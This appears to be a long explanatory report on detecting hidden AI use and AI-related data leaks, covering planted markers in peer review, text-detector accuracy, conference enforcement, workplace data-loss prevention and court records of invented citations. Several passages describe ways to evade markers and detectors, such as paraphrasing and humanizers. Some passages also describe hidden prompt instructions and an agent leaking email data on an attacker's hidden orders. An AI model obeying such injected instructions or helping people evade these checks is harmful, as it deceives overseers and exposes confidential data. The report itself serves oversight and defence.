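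Nobody had to judge the prose. A clerk who has never read a machine learning paper can search a review for two phrases. False positives are rare because the organizers drew the phrases at random, without regard to how anyone writes. Suppose an honest review happens to contain 10 of the 170,000 phrases. The chance that both of the phrases drawn for that paper are among the 10 is:

(10 ÷ 170,000) × (9 ÷ 169,999) ≈ 3 in a billion

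Even if all of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban were like this one, the chance of falsely flagging at least one would be about 1 in 6,000. The organizers put the actual chance at 1 in 10,000.

The method comes from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), which explains why an unusual habit of style would be a worse signal. Such a signal would repeatedly flag the few honest reviewers who have that habit. A random phrase avoids this problem because it changes with every paper, so no reviewer can use it out of habit.

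### What the marker missed

Agarwal and colleagues describe the marker as easy to evade and think it may catch only the most careless violations. It works when a reviewer uploads the PDF and copies the AI's answer into the review. A reviewer could delete the phrases, rewrite the answer or remove the hidden instruction, which was public knowledge for almost the entire review period. The marker also misses anyone who writes a review and asks AI to polish it without uploading the paper, because the AI never receives the instruction.

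AI models also sometimes ignore the instruction. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed it more than 80% of the time. Rao and colleagues had more success with an invented citation, which appeared in 98.6% of AI-written reviews when they hid the instruction in white text. More than 94% of marked reviews kept their marker after another AI model paraphrased them. But these tests used older models. Attackers also use hidden instructions, so developers have a good reason to make new models ignore them, and markers that work now may soon stop working.

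A later anonymous survey of reviewers gives an idea of how many violations the marker missed. Some of the organizers and other researchers ran the survey, reported in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), and left out reviewers the conference had caught. Among respondents under the ban, 22.5% admitted to using AI. If reviewers under the ban wrote as many reviews each as the average reviewer, there were about 10,000 of them, so more than 2,000 broke the ban undetected. The marker would then have caught about one violator in five. The true share caught could be lower, because only about 7% of all reviewers answered the survey, and violators may have been reluctant to take part or to confess.

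The researchers also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a commercial text detector. It classified 41% of the reviews by people who had asked for the ban as partly or wholly AI-written, and 53% of those by people who had merely accepted it. The marker flagged 1.5%, or about one review for every 30 flagged by Pangram. Some of the reviews Pangram flagged may not have broken the rules, since the ban allowed grammar checkers.

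Still, the ban seems to have had an effect. Some reviewers who were willing to follow either policy received one at random. Pangram detected AI text in 52% of reviews written under the ban and 65% of those written under the permissive policy. An imperfect detector is well suited to this kind of comparison, because errors that are equally common in both groups can't create a difference between them. Accusing an individual requires a much more accurate detector.

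The permissive policy was even harder to enforce. Of the reviewers under it, 36.5% admitted to at least one forbidden use, such as asking AI for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. A text detector would not catch a reviewer who reworded a chatbot's judgment.

### What examiners noticed

Without a planted marker, an overseer has only the text, and experts who read it may not notice that AI was used. *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at the University of Reading in the summer of 2023. The researchers submitted 63 psychology exam papers written entirely by GPT-4 under the names of 33 invented students, and the examiners did not know about the experiment.

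The examiners flagged only four of the 63 papers, or 6%, and mentioned AI in only two of those cases. The AI papers earned grades about half a classification boundary higher than those of real students. The examiners had been advised to watch for answers that seemed too good to be true, and ChatGPT was in the news every day, but their expertise in psychology did not extend to recognizing AI text.

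With so few papers, the true detection rate could be from about 2% to 15%. The experiment also can't show how often examiners accuse honest students, because nobody knew which of the real students had used AI. People with long experience of chatbots might do better, but text from newer models may be harder to recognize. *Reimagining pharmacology education*, a 2026 review, describes human and AI text as increasingly difficult to tell apart and cites a study in which 97% of AI-written assessments went undetected. That figure matches the share of Reading papers for which no examiner mentioned AI, so the study is probably the same experiment and not further evidence.

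### How accurate text detectors are

Text detectors look for statistical patterns that most readers would miss. Some measure how predictable the wording is to a language model, since AI tends to choose likely words. Commercial detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero are trained on large collections of human texts and AI-written counterparts. Both kinds produce a score or a label, which the overseer can't confirm by reading the text as they could with a planted phrase.

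*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 50,156 peer reviews. The human reviews dated from 2017 or earlier, before anyone could have used a chatbot. The researchers had AI models polish some of these and write other reviews from scratch. The table shows how often the two commercial detectors labeled a review as AI-written.

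| Type of review | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Written entirely by AI | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| Written by a person and polished by AI | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Written by a person without AI | 0% | 1% |

These detectors are far better than the examiners in Reading. The best free detector in the test caught only about 70% of the fully AI-written reviews. The commercial results may somewhat overstate accuracy because those detectors may have been trained on the old reviews, which were public.

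Polished reviews are a problem for any overseer who permits polishing but forbids AI-written text, because a detector may mistake them for AI-written ones. False positives also depended on which AI model did the polishing. Pangram's rate was 0.5% for reviews polished by GPT-5 and 5.5% for those polished by a Qwen model. Under a total ban, Pangram would have missed about 75% of the polished reviews because it classified them as human.

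Some people run AI text through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites it to evade detectors. Humanizers reduced the share of fully AI-written reviews that Pangram labeled as AI from 100% to 45%, although it labeled another 48% as mixed. GPTZero still caught 87%. But it also flagged 66% of the human reviews that a chatbot had polished and a humanizer had then rewritten. An honest reviewer who uses a humanizer to avoid a false accusation could therefore make one more likely.

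Detectors can also label a review as AI when a person did much of the work. When an AI model expanded key points taken from a person's review, Pangram labeled 93% of the results as AI, even though the assessment was the person's. That matters for Pangram's widely reported claim that AI had fully generated 21% of the reviews (15,899) at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Saha and colleagues argue that the figure probably includes many reviews to which people contributed. It may be a fair estimate of heavy AI use, but it doesn't measure how many reviewers had stopped judging the papers themselves.

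### How often a flag is right

As in the earlier example of 50,000 documents, even a seemingly accurate detector can be wrong in most of its flags when violations are rare. How often it is right depends partly on the base rate, which is the fraction of all texts that AI wrote. If *p* is the base rate, *s* the fraction of AI texts that the detector flags and *f* the fraction of human texts that it flags, then:

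fraction of flags that are right = *sp* ÷ (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Take a detector that flags 90% of AI texts and 1% of human ones, and run it on 10,000 texts.

| Base rate | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,800 | 80 | 96% |
| 5% | 450 | 95 | 83% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |

A flag from the same detector with the same settings is strong evidence in an organization where AI writing is common, but is right only slightly more than half the time where it is rare. An overseer who doesn't know how common AI writing is therefore can't interpret a flag. A high rate of flags is some evidence that it is common. If a detector with a 1% false positive rate flags 20% of texts, false positives can explain only a small part of those flags.

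If a detector's false positive rate is low enough, most of its flags will be right even when AI use is rare. Saha and colleagues cite Pangram's own estimate that it wrongly flags about 1 in 10,000 fully human texts. At that rate, about 99% of flags would be right even if only 1% of texts involved AI.

But *f* is an average over everyone who obeyed the rules, including people who had AI polish their reviews where the rules allow it. Suppose that of 10,000 reviews, AI wrote 500, people wrote 3,000 and had AI polish them, and people wrote 6,500 without AI. At the rates that Saha and colleagues measured, Pangram would flag about 492 of the AI reviews and 93 of the polished ones. About one in six flagged reviews would then come from a reviewer who had followed the rules. The vendor's figure of 1 in 10,000 would be correct, but an overseer who relied on it would badly underestimate the number of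 these false flags.

### Thresholds at NeurIPS

The 2026 NeurIPS conference, another large meeting on machine learning, used Pangram to reject papers from its position-paper track, which is for papers that argue a point of view. The track required authors to write the text themselves and use AI only for copy-editing or similarly minor changes. Pangram divides a paper into passages, called windows, and flags each one it rates as more than 75% likely to contain AI text (NeurIPS, 2026). The paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged, so a paper can score 100% even if AI did not write every word.

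The organizers worried that a long window might count as AI-generated because of a few sentences, so they repeated the analysis with shorter ones.

| Window size | Papers scoring 50% or more | Papers scoring 90% or more | Papers scoring 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 to 350 words | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| About 100 words | 62.3% | 12.7% | 2.2% |

The fraction of papers scoring at least 90% fell by more than two-thirds, even though both analyses used the same papers. The fraction scoring at least 50% changed much less, presumably because a few unflagged windows can pull a high score below 90% but rarely pull a paper below 50%. An overseer can conclude little from a score of 95% without knowing the window size.

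The organizers chose the shorter windows to reduce false positives, although this made the test easier to pass. Three of the 10 papers they had ChatGPT write scored below 90%. The organizers then combined the score with other evidence.

| Score | Other evidence | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None required | Rejected | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had submitted several papers alone, or had another paper rejected | Rejected | 79 |
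| 50% or more | The authors denied using AI or did not declare it | Rejected | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Authors had to supply evidence or face rejection | 123 |

In total, the organizers rejected 178 papers, or 18.4% of submissions, normally without a right of appeal. There is good evidence that these authors had used AI in some way. None of the 159 papers from a similar conference in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, scored even 50%, which suggests a false positive rate below about 2% for papers written without AI. There is much less evidence that the detector can separate permitted copy-editing from forbidden writing. The organizers tested this on 10 passages. Pangram flagged none of the permitted edits, but that result is compatible with a false positive rate as high as 26%.

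A whole paper provides more evidence than a short review. Saha and colleagues note that if Pangram's errors were independent, a paper that AI had only polished would be very unlikely to have more than half its windows flagged. But an author's style runs through the entire paper, so if it causes an error in one window, it may cause errors in others too. Nobody has measured how strong this effect is.

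The same doubt applies to the 79 papers for which the organizers required a lower score. Another rejected paper by the same author is good additional evidence if the two results are independent. But if Pangram mistakes that author's style for AI writing, it will make the same mistake in both papers, and the second result adds little. A false declaration is better evidence because it doesn't come from the detector, but some authors may have left the declaration blank by mistake.

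### Detectors as a reason to look closer

In November 2025, ICLR announced that it would reject papers with extensive undisclosed AI use, but that a detector's result would only lead to a closer look. A senior reviewer had to find concrete evidence, such as a false claim or an invented reference, before the conference acted.

To check reviews, ICLR's organizers ran two detectors on more than 75,000 texts, according to the conference's retrospective. They told the area chairs, who supervise the reviewers, only when both detectors labeled a review as entirely AI-generated. The area chairs then considered this along with other signs of poor quality. The organizers rejected 779 papers for rule violations of all kinds but gave no separate count for AI-written text, so the results can't be compared with those at NeurIPS.

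Requiring two detectors to agree helps only if they make different mistakes. At the error rates Saha and colleagues found for polished reviews, two detectors that erred independently would both wrongly flag about 0.1% of polished reviews. If they tended to misjudge the same reviews, the rate could be as high as 3.1%.

ICLR's approach protects honest writers better, but it misses careful violators, because a reviewer who lets AI write an accurate review leaves no false claim for an area chair to find. In practice, ICLR punished hidden AI use less than it punished bad work that AI may have produced. That is sensible for an overseer who cares mainly about quality, but one who has promised a client that no AI will see their documents needs another method.

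### Choosing the passage

A flag can also depend on which part of a text somebody submits. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* (July 2026), the essayist Freddie deBoer responded to an accusation that he had used AI. The detector Pangram labeled a section of about 300 words from one of his essays as 100% AI-written, with high confidence. When he entered the whole essay of about 5,000 words, Pangram labeled it as 100% human-written, also with high confidence. DeBoer says he wrote all of it himself.

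One case can't show how common such contradictions are, but it shows a risk for anyone who receives an accusation with a detector score attached. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of passages and an accuser tries 20, there is an 18% chance of at least one flag, assuming the errors are independent. The accuser may then show the overseer only the flagged passage. An overseer should therefore decide what text to test before seeing any results, and test the work of everyone in the same position the same way.

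### Writers who are not native speakers

Scarfe and colleagues cite earlier evidence that detectors flagged non-native English writers more often than native ones. Newer detectors may have reduced this problem. Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, reports another blogger's finding that the detector Pangram flagged none of 150 articles published in the *Pan African Review* before 2024. This is weak evidence about non-native writers, since many African authors have used English all their lives and the journal's editors may have corrected the articles. Some of the articles may also have been in Pangram's training data.

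The problem may now have more to do with how people use AI. Saha and colleagues found that detectors falsely flagged human reviews translated with AI about as often as those polished with it. If someone drafts in Korean and translates the text with a chatbot, all the ideas are their own, but nearly every English word comes from the chatbot. Non-native writers have more reason to do this, so a detector could flag them more often even if it gives identical text the same score no matter who wrote it. An overseer can reduce the harm by stating beforehand whether translation counts as forbidden AI use, and by asking about translation before drawing conclusions from a flag.

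### Acting on a score

An overseer who doesn't understand how a detector works can still decide in advance which actions its results can justify. A flag with a 48% chance of being right justifies asking someone questions, but not dismissing them. Scarfe and colleagues quote GPTZero's advice that schools should not use its results to punish students. A planted marker can justify a penalty with little other evidence once someone has ruled out innocent explanations, because the chance of a coincidence is known and tiny.

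Other evidence can strengthen a weak flag enough to meet a reasonable standard of proof. Suppose an investigator finds something that is ten times as common among violators as among honest writers, such as a writer's false statement about how they wrote the text. If this evidence is independent of the detector, it raises the probability of a violation from 48% to about 90%.

Authors accused of hidden AI use also need a way to show that the detector is wrong. For each of the 123 borderline papers, NeurIPS asked for a draft from before any AI use, a draft from just after the main AI edits, and the final version. Authors had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that they had checked its changes. Someone who can't judge a paper's argument can still see whether a full draft existed before the AI edits. But honest authors may not have kept old drafts, and dishonest ones could fabricate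 them afterwards. Telling people before they start that they must keep drafts is fairer than demanding drafts after an accusation.

NeurIPS offered this appeal only where it considered its evidence weaker. That saves work, but a very high score doesn't rule out a mistake caused by an unusual writing style, and authors with the highest scores had no routine way to point one out. Appeals matter most where the penalty is severe. Successful appeals also show the overseer some of the detector's false positives.

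Asking authors to explain their work, as in a comprehension audit, can help too. In *Experiences of nursing and medical students with the use of Artificial Intelligence*, a study in Uganda, some students recommended oral examinations as a remedy for AI misuse. A poor explanation is much more relevant to a rule like the one at NeurIPS, which was meant to ensure that people had developed and checked the ideas, than to a total ban, which covers even polishing with AI. Nervousness or poor spoken English can also make an honest author look guilty.

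Controlling how people do the work may be easier than working out afterwards how they did it. Scarfe and colleagues call a return to supervised exams a simple way to tackle cheating with AI, although it would not solve the problem for coursework. They also think education will inevitably integrate AI. NeurIPS is testing an AI tool built into its reviewing system, which could let organizers see how reviewers use AI without guessing from their prose. But reviewers can still use a private chatbot. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which workers preferred a commercial AI tool to the ones their employer had approved, so an official tool will reduce hidden use only if people want to use it.

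## How leaks of confidential data into AI tools come to light

A text detector can sometimes reveal that an employee used a private chatbot, but not what the employee typed into it. A chatbot may draft the same reply to a complaint whether the employee pasted in the customer's whole file or wrote "customer A" and filled in the name afterwards. To tell a leak from harmless use, an overseer needs a record of what data left the company.

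### Records of outgoing data

A network log lists the sites each work computer contacted, when, and how much data it sent. Encryption usually hides the content, so the log may show that someone sent 40 kilobytes to a chatbot at 10:15, but not whether the data was a customer list or a press release. Almost anyone can read such a log, but it shows only that a leak was possible.

Data-loss-prevention software examines the content itself. Companies install it on work computers, in browsers, or at a point in the network where it can decrypt traffic. It typically works like this:

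1. The company writes rules about what must not leave. A rule can describe a pattern, such as a 16-digit card number, or list exact values, such as every account number in the customer database.
2. When an employee pastes text into a website or uploads a file, the software compares the content with the rules.
3. If something matches, the software warns the employee, blocks the transfer or alerts the security staff.

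Pattern rules also flag harmless text that resembles confidential data. The last digit of a card number is a check digit calculated from the others, so a rule that tests it flags only about one in ten random 16-digit numbers. A company whose order numbers have 16 digits will still get many false alarms. Matching against a list of exact values avoids most of them. But neither kind of rule will catch an employee who describes a planned takeover in their own words, because a business strategy has no fixed pattern.

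Account records can be the most informative evidence of a leak. If a company pays for business accounts with an AI provider, its administrators can often see who used the tool and, depending on the contract and settings, read the conversations. The provider may have the same records for an employee's personal account, but the company normally can't access them.

Decoy data consists of fake records or passwords that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. A company might add invented customers to its database, each with an email address that the company controls. If a message arrives at one of these addresses, someone has copied the record. Like the phrases that ICML planted in papers, decoys cause few false alarms and don't require an expert. But a decoy exposes a leak only when somebody uses it, and a leaked record may stay unused on an AI provider's servers for years.

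A company can detect some leaks by adding records of invented customers to its database and having its software look for these decoys in outgoing text. This works better for bulk copying than for everyday leaks. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 records in a database are decoys. An employee who pastes 50 records at random has about a 40% chance of including at least one. But an employee who pastes the file of a customer they are helping won't include a decoy, because that customer is real.

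### Who noticed in known cases

In the summer of 2025, Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend US federal networks, reportedly uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. The upload set off internal security alerts and led the Department of Homeland Security to review whether it had exposed federal information, according to four department officials cited in TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*. The public found out only when Politico reported the story in January 2026. Senator Grassley (2026) then wrote to Gottumukkala to request a list of the documents and the review's findings, and to ask whether anyone had tried to have OpenAI remove the files.

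If the reporting is correct, the department learned of the upload from an automated alert and Congress learned of it from the press. The alert did not establish whether the upload was a violation. CISA said Gottumukkala had permission for "short-term and limited" use of ChatGPT, so somebody had to compare the documents with the terms of that permission. Encouragingly, the alerts worked even though the person who uploaded the documents ran the agency. But a cybersecurity agency is more likely than most employers to have such alerts and people who can interpret them.

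In 2023, Samsung engineers accidentally leaked source code by uploading it to ChatGPT, according to an internal memo reported by The Japan Times (2023). The memo gave no specifics, according to Fortune (2023), so it doesn't show how the company noticed the leak. KED Global's *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools* adds that an engineer had wanted to check the code for errors, and that Samsung had previously let its engineers use ChatGPT to fix problems with source code. An alert for every visit to ChatGPT would therefore have flagged many people doing what the company allowed.

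A leak can also come to light because of another problem with the work. In the Australian state of Victoria, a child protection worker used ChatGPT to draft a court report about a young child. The worker's department reported this to the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC) in December 2023, according to OVIC's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024). OVIC investigated both whether the personal information was accurate and whether it was protected from misuse. A supervisor who suspects that a chatbot wrote part of a report would naturally also ask what information the worker entered into it.

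An employer that finds a leak may still not know what leaked. The Dutch city of Eindhoven reported that employees had uploaded personal data about citizens and colleagues to public AI tools. Westhoeve (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, describes the leak's scope and impact as unclear. A city in that position can't easily tell which citizens to warn.

### What staff admit and what employers find

Surveys suggest that many more such leaks happen than become known. The survey by Gillespie and colleagues, which KPMG helped fund, ran from November 2024 to January 2025 and included more than 32,000 workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. The full report is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025).

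PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026) reports a newer survey. Wakefield Research questioned 1,250 office professionals in Australia, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States in April 2026. All worked outside IT at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. PagerDuty, which sponsored the survey, sells software for handling IT failures.

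| What employees said they had done | Survey | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded company information, such as financial, sales or customer data, to a public AI tool | University of Melbourne and KPMG | 48% |
| Entered customer data into a public AI tool | PagerDuty | 34% |
| Entered confidential company documents or strategies into a public AI tool | PagerDuty | 31% |
| Avoided revealing AI use, or presented AI content as their own | University of Melbourne and KPMG | 57% |
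| Shared AI-assisted work without disclosing the AI's help | PagerDuty | 38% |

The University of Melbourne and KPMG figures cover employees who use AI and count anyone who had ever done these things, even "rarely". Only 34% had uploaded company information at least sometimes. About two in five had at least sometimes avoided revealing AI use, and a similar share had at least sometimes presented AI content as their own.

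The 57% figure also includes more than violations, because the questions did not cover whether anyone was entitled to know about the AI use. In *Why your employees are lying about using AI*, Redelinghuys (2026), who manages a regional branch of a security company, treats the figure as the share who "actively conceal" their use. The questions do not support a claim that strong.

PagerDuty also gives a rare indication of how often employers find out. Among respondents who had used AI for work, 66% had used tools they believed company policy did not allow. As a result, 53% received informal feedback and 48% faced formal consequences, such as a warning or disciplinary action. This suggests employers catch about half of the people who break their AI rules.

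The detection rate for individual violations could still be tiny. Suppose each of these people used a forbidden tool 50 times, with the same independent chance of getting caught each time. If that chance were 1.3%, 48% of them would be caught at least once, even though nearly 99% of the uses went undetected.

The 48% may also be too high. Together with the 66%, it implies that almost a third of office workers who use AI at these companies have faced formal consequences for it. Some respondents may have counted pop-up warnings as formal consequences. The question also covered all unauthorized use, including use that leaked nothing.

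Regulators hear of far fewer cases than employees admit to. In August 2024, *Caution*, a notice from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), mentioned "several" recent reports of employees sharing personal data, such as patients' or customers' details, with chatbots. The gap doesn't show how many leaks employers miss, because an employer may know of a leak and not report it, and one report can cover many employees.

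Most published counts of what monitoring software catches come from the companies that sell it, which benefit from large numbers and whose customers presumably bought the software because they were worried about leaks. More importantly, a count of alerts leaves out every leak that no rule matched. As with seeding defects in a report, an employer can measure its own detection rate by asking a few employees to send fake customer files and strategy memos to a chatbot, then counting how many set off an alert.

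### Leaks that records miss or obscure

Half of the respondents to PagerDuty's survey had used personal devices to complete work tasks with AI. An employer's mail system has a record if an employee first emails a file to a private address, but the employer may have no record if the employee photographs the screen or types the details into a phone.

Leaks are also hard to spot when the person has permission to use the system. *Misbruik van persoonsgegevens door gemeenteambtenaren* (2026), a Dutch report on municipal staff who misuse personal data, describes a case in the town of Brunssum that did not involve AI. An employee used the town's systems to look up personal data and passed it to criminals. Brunssum called in national investigators, who established the misuse. The report warns that silence about such cases can make them seem rarer than they are. The employee's search log might have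 looked much like that of someone doing ordinary work. An overseer with no expertise in data security could still compare each search with the employee's assigned cases and ask about searches that match none of them. For approved AI tools, the equivalent would be to check whether the employee had a current task that involved the uploaded file.

Alerts can also overwhelm the people who have to read them. Suppose the employees of a large company send 50,000 prompts a day to AI tools, and 100 of these contain confidential data. Software that flags 80% of the leaks and 1% of the other prompts will produce 579 alerts a day, of which 80 are actual leaks. At five minutes each, reviewing them will take about 48 hours, a full workday for six people.

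Even with five minutes to review an alert, a security analyst who sees a page of code may not be able to tell whether it is a trade secret or comes from a public project. The engineer who sent it is the most likely to know, but has a reason to call it harmless. It would be better to send such alerts to whoever is responsible for the data, such as the head of the engineering team, although that person would then have less time for other work.

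AI agents make these problems worse. An agent that an employee has connected to a mailbox and shared folders can read thousands of files without the employee pasting anything. The data may pass directly between two outside companies' servers, leaving no record on the office network or the employee's computer. The storage service may log every file the agent opens, but if the agent uses the employee's login, the log may not distinguish the agent's activity from the employee's. Giving each agent its own login would help to tell them apart.

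The agent may also summarize or translate a confidential document before sending it elsewhere, so software that looks for exact matches will miss it. Decoy files, such as a folder of fake passwords that no person has a reason to open, also become less useful, because an agent that indexes every file will open them. The company then has to ignore alarms about opened decoys and rely on alarms that go off when somebody tries one of the fake passwords.

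If an AI agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email, it can leak data without any employee knowing. Nobody can then confess or report a colleague, so the company can detect the leak only through its records.

### Monitoring and willingness to disclose

Software that reads everything employees type into a browser will also read their messages to doctors and union representatives. If it saves the text behind each alert, it creates another collection of confidential data that could leak. An employer can reduce both risks by storing only the time, the destination and the rule that matched. But then the reviewer can't see what the employee sent, which makes alerts harder to interpret.

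Monitoring may also discourage people from admitting mistakes. In a survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, about two in five employees at organizations that use AI said it had increased monitoring and surveillance at work. The two organizations warn that such controls can reduce trust if employees see them as a sign of distrust, but their survey didn't test whether monitored employees disclose less. In PagerDuty's survey, 33% of those who used AI for work said they would hide it to avoid scrutiny from managers, and 29% said they would not hide it at all. Senior leaders were more willing than respondents in general to use AI without telling anyone if asking risked a refusal (46% against 39%). Rules that apply only to junior staff would therefore miss some of the people with access to the most sensitive documents.

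Among employees who use AI, uploading sensitive or copyrighted material to public tools is most common where the employer has banned generative AI (67%) and least common where it has no policy (33%), according to the University of Melbourne and KPMG. They suggest that bans may be ineffective, but these figures leave out people who obeyed a ban by not using AI.

If a ban cut the number of AI users in a company from 60 to 20, and the share of users who upload sensitive data rose from 33% to 67%, the number of people uploading it would still fall from about 20 to about 13. Some employers, such as Samsung, also impose a ban because they have already had a leak.

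AI use can stay hidden even when employers provide approved tools. In the same survey, 42% of employees who used AI at work had tools from their employer, but 70% used free public ones. PagerDuty found that 44% had used AI to get around the limitations of approved tools. It also found that 72% thought they understood how to use AI for their job better than the team that managed it, which may make them less inclined to follow that team's rules.

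Westhoeve argues that people may hide their mistakes if they fear a penalty for each one, and Redelinghuys argues that employers should make disclosure safe. Both arguments are plausible, but neither writer offers data showing that an amnesty increases disclosure.

An employer with good network logs could test whether an amnesty makes employees more likely to admit using public chatbots. Suppose the logs show that 200 employees sent large amounts of text to these tools in the past three months. The employer could offer an amnesty in randomly chosen departments with about half of these employees, then ask all staff whether they had used such tools. If 60 of the 100 known users offered the amnesty admit it, compared with 20 of the 100 not offered it, the amnesty probably made a large difference. Employees who used their own phones might respond differently, since they have less reason to think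 the employer already knows.

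## Incident databases and the duty to report

Courts have produced an unusually good public record of unverified AI output, because a judge who discovers that a lawyer has cited a nonexistent case will often describe it in a decision anyone can read. An employer that discovers a leak, by contrast, can keep quiet about it.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began collecting these decisions in April 2025 to find out how serious the problem was. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes decisions in which the court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by generative AI, and discussed this in more than a passing remark. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although Charlotin includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. Most entries involve fake citations, while others involve real cases that a party misquoted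 or misdescribed.

The database listed 486 decisions in October 2025, according to Cronkite News (2025), and 712 by the end of December, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The total had reached 2,334 by November 23, 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). But the number of new decisions seems to be falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first eight weeks of the fourth.

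Some of this decline probably reflects delays in adding decisions to the database. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from earlier years. Since the database had only 712 entries at the end of 2025, Charlotin must have found about 230 of them later. The latest quarters will probably grow in the same way. Still, 117 decisions in eight weeks is a pace of about 200 per quarter, and late additions would have to more than double that to match the spring level.

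Charlotin mostly credits better AI models for the decline, but the models have not improved steadily. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft legal documents. About 25% of the citations from the early models were fake, compared with 1.2% from the best 2024 model and 6.6% from GPT-5.1. Their tests end with models from late 2025, so they can't explain what happened in 2026. Lawyers may also be checking more, or judges may have tired of writing about the problem. The remaining errors may also be harder to notice, in which case the count would fall even if the filings had not improved.

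### Who noticed the fake cases

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury. In 2023 his lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers couldn't find them and told the court. When the judge asked for copies, the passenger's lawyers submitted texts that ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, largely because they had stood by the fake decisions after others challenged them.

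Charlotin's database has columns for the court, the type of party, the AI tool and the penalty, but none for who noticed the problem. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, read the orders in 114 US cases involving lawyers, but did not separate the fakes that opponents found from those that courts found.

The descriptions in the database seldom show who caught the fake citation either. Of the 28 entries dated between May 15 and June 1, 2025, two indicate that the opponent challenged the citation, two indicate that the court discovered it, and 24 leave this unclear. In one of the four clear cases, from Israel, the plaintiffs quoted one of the judge's own earlier judgments to her. She looked it up and found that it neither contained the quoted sentence nor dealt with the legal question. Bloomberg Government reports that opposing lawyers often flag the fakes and that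 judges sometimes do, but reliably measuring each group's share would require reading the filings that led up to each decision.

Opposing lawyers miss some fake quotations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal decided in September 2025, 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fake. The appeals court discovered this and fined the lawyer who wrote the brief $10,000. It refused to award the other side any legal fees because the opposing lawyers had not reported the fakes. They learned of the fakes only when the court ordered the brief's writer to explain, according to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*.

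The same article describes two similar appeals from 2026. In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, about half of the cases cited in a brief either did not exist or came from a different court than the brief claimed. The judges asked the government's lawyer whether the government should have noticed. In *Landberg v. City of New York*, judges preparing for a hearing found at least three apparently fictitious cases and ten misleading citations. The city's lawyer said she had read the brief but concentrated on the part about the city. Opposing lawyers are paid to protect their clients, which only sometimes requires a full check, and because both defendants had already won in the lower court, their lawyers may have seen little reason to check every citation.

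Nobody can list the fake citations that both the opponent and the court missed, but some come to light later. Reason's *AI in Court* reports that a California trial judge issued an order citing invented cases that one side's lawyer had introduced and the other side's had failed to spot. Charlotin also lists a California judgment, reversed in May 2026, in which both a lawyer and a judge had relied on invented case law.

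Courts could estimate how many fakes go undetected by having clerks check a sample of filings before seeing the opponent's reply. Suppose the clerks find fakes in 50 filings, the opponents find them in 60, and 40 of these filings are the same. The opponents have caught 40 of the clerks' 50, or 80%. If they catch 80% of all filings with fakes, there are 75 in total. The two groups together found 70, so both missed five. The true number would probably be higher, because clerks are more likely to miss a fake that a lawyer has missed.

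### Why courts are good at finding fake citations

A legal citation normally gives the volume and page where a decision begins, so a clerk who knows nothing about aviation law can check whether an aviation case exists. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) explains how to do this with free tools from the nonprofit Free Law Project. But the check depends on good records. Liu and colleagues tested AI models on 132 genuine citations that were missing from the main free US database. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of them and GPT-5 flagged 25%. Canada has a free national database with much better coverage, and one Canadian tribunal assumed that anyone could confirm a case with a simple search.

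Courts also give opposing lawyers a reason to look for fake citations. A lawyer who exposes one damages the opponent's credibility and may be paid for the work. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes an October 2025 decision in which a court awarded a plaintiff's lawyer fees for dealing with the defendant's citation errors. The court let the defendant refile the motion without the fake cases, but not replace them with real ones. In another case, the firm that found the fakes received $59,500. Researchers who have AI models debate each other are trying to create this kind of opponent artificially.

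The invented references in Deloitte's report for the Australian government were just as easy to look up, but nobody was paid to look for faults in the report. The department that commissioned it had no obvious reason to distrust it, so finding them depended on an outside academic who happened to know the field.

Academic papers rarely have a paid opponent either. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that the papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 invented references. Journals and the moderators of preprint servers, which publish papers before peer review, caught only a fraction of them. Reviewers could have looked up any of these references, but they are usually unpaid and are judging the argument. Even when a violation is easy to check, somebody needs a reason to check for it.

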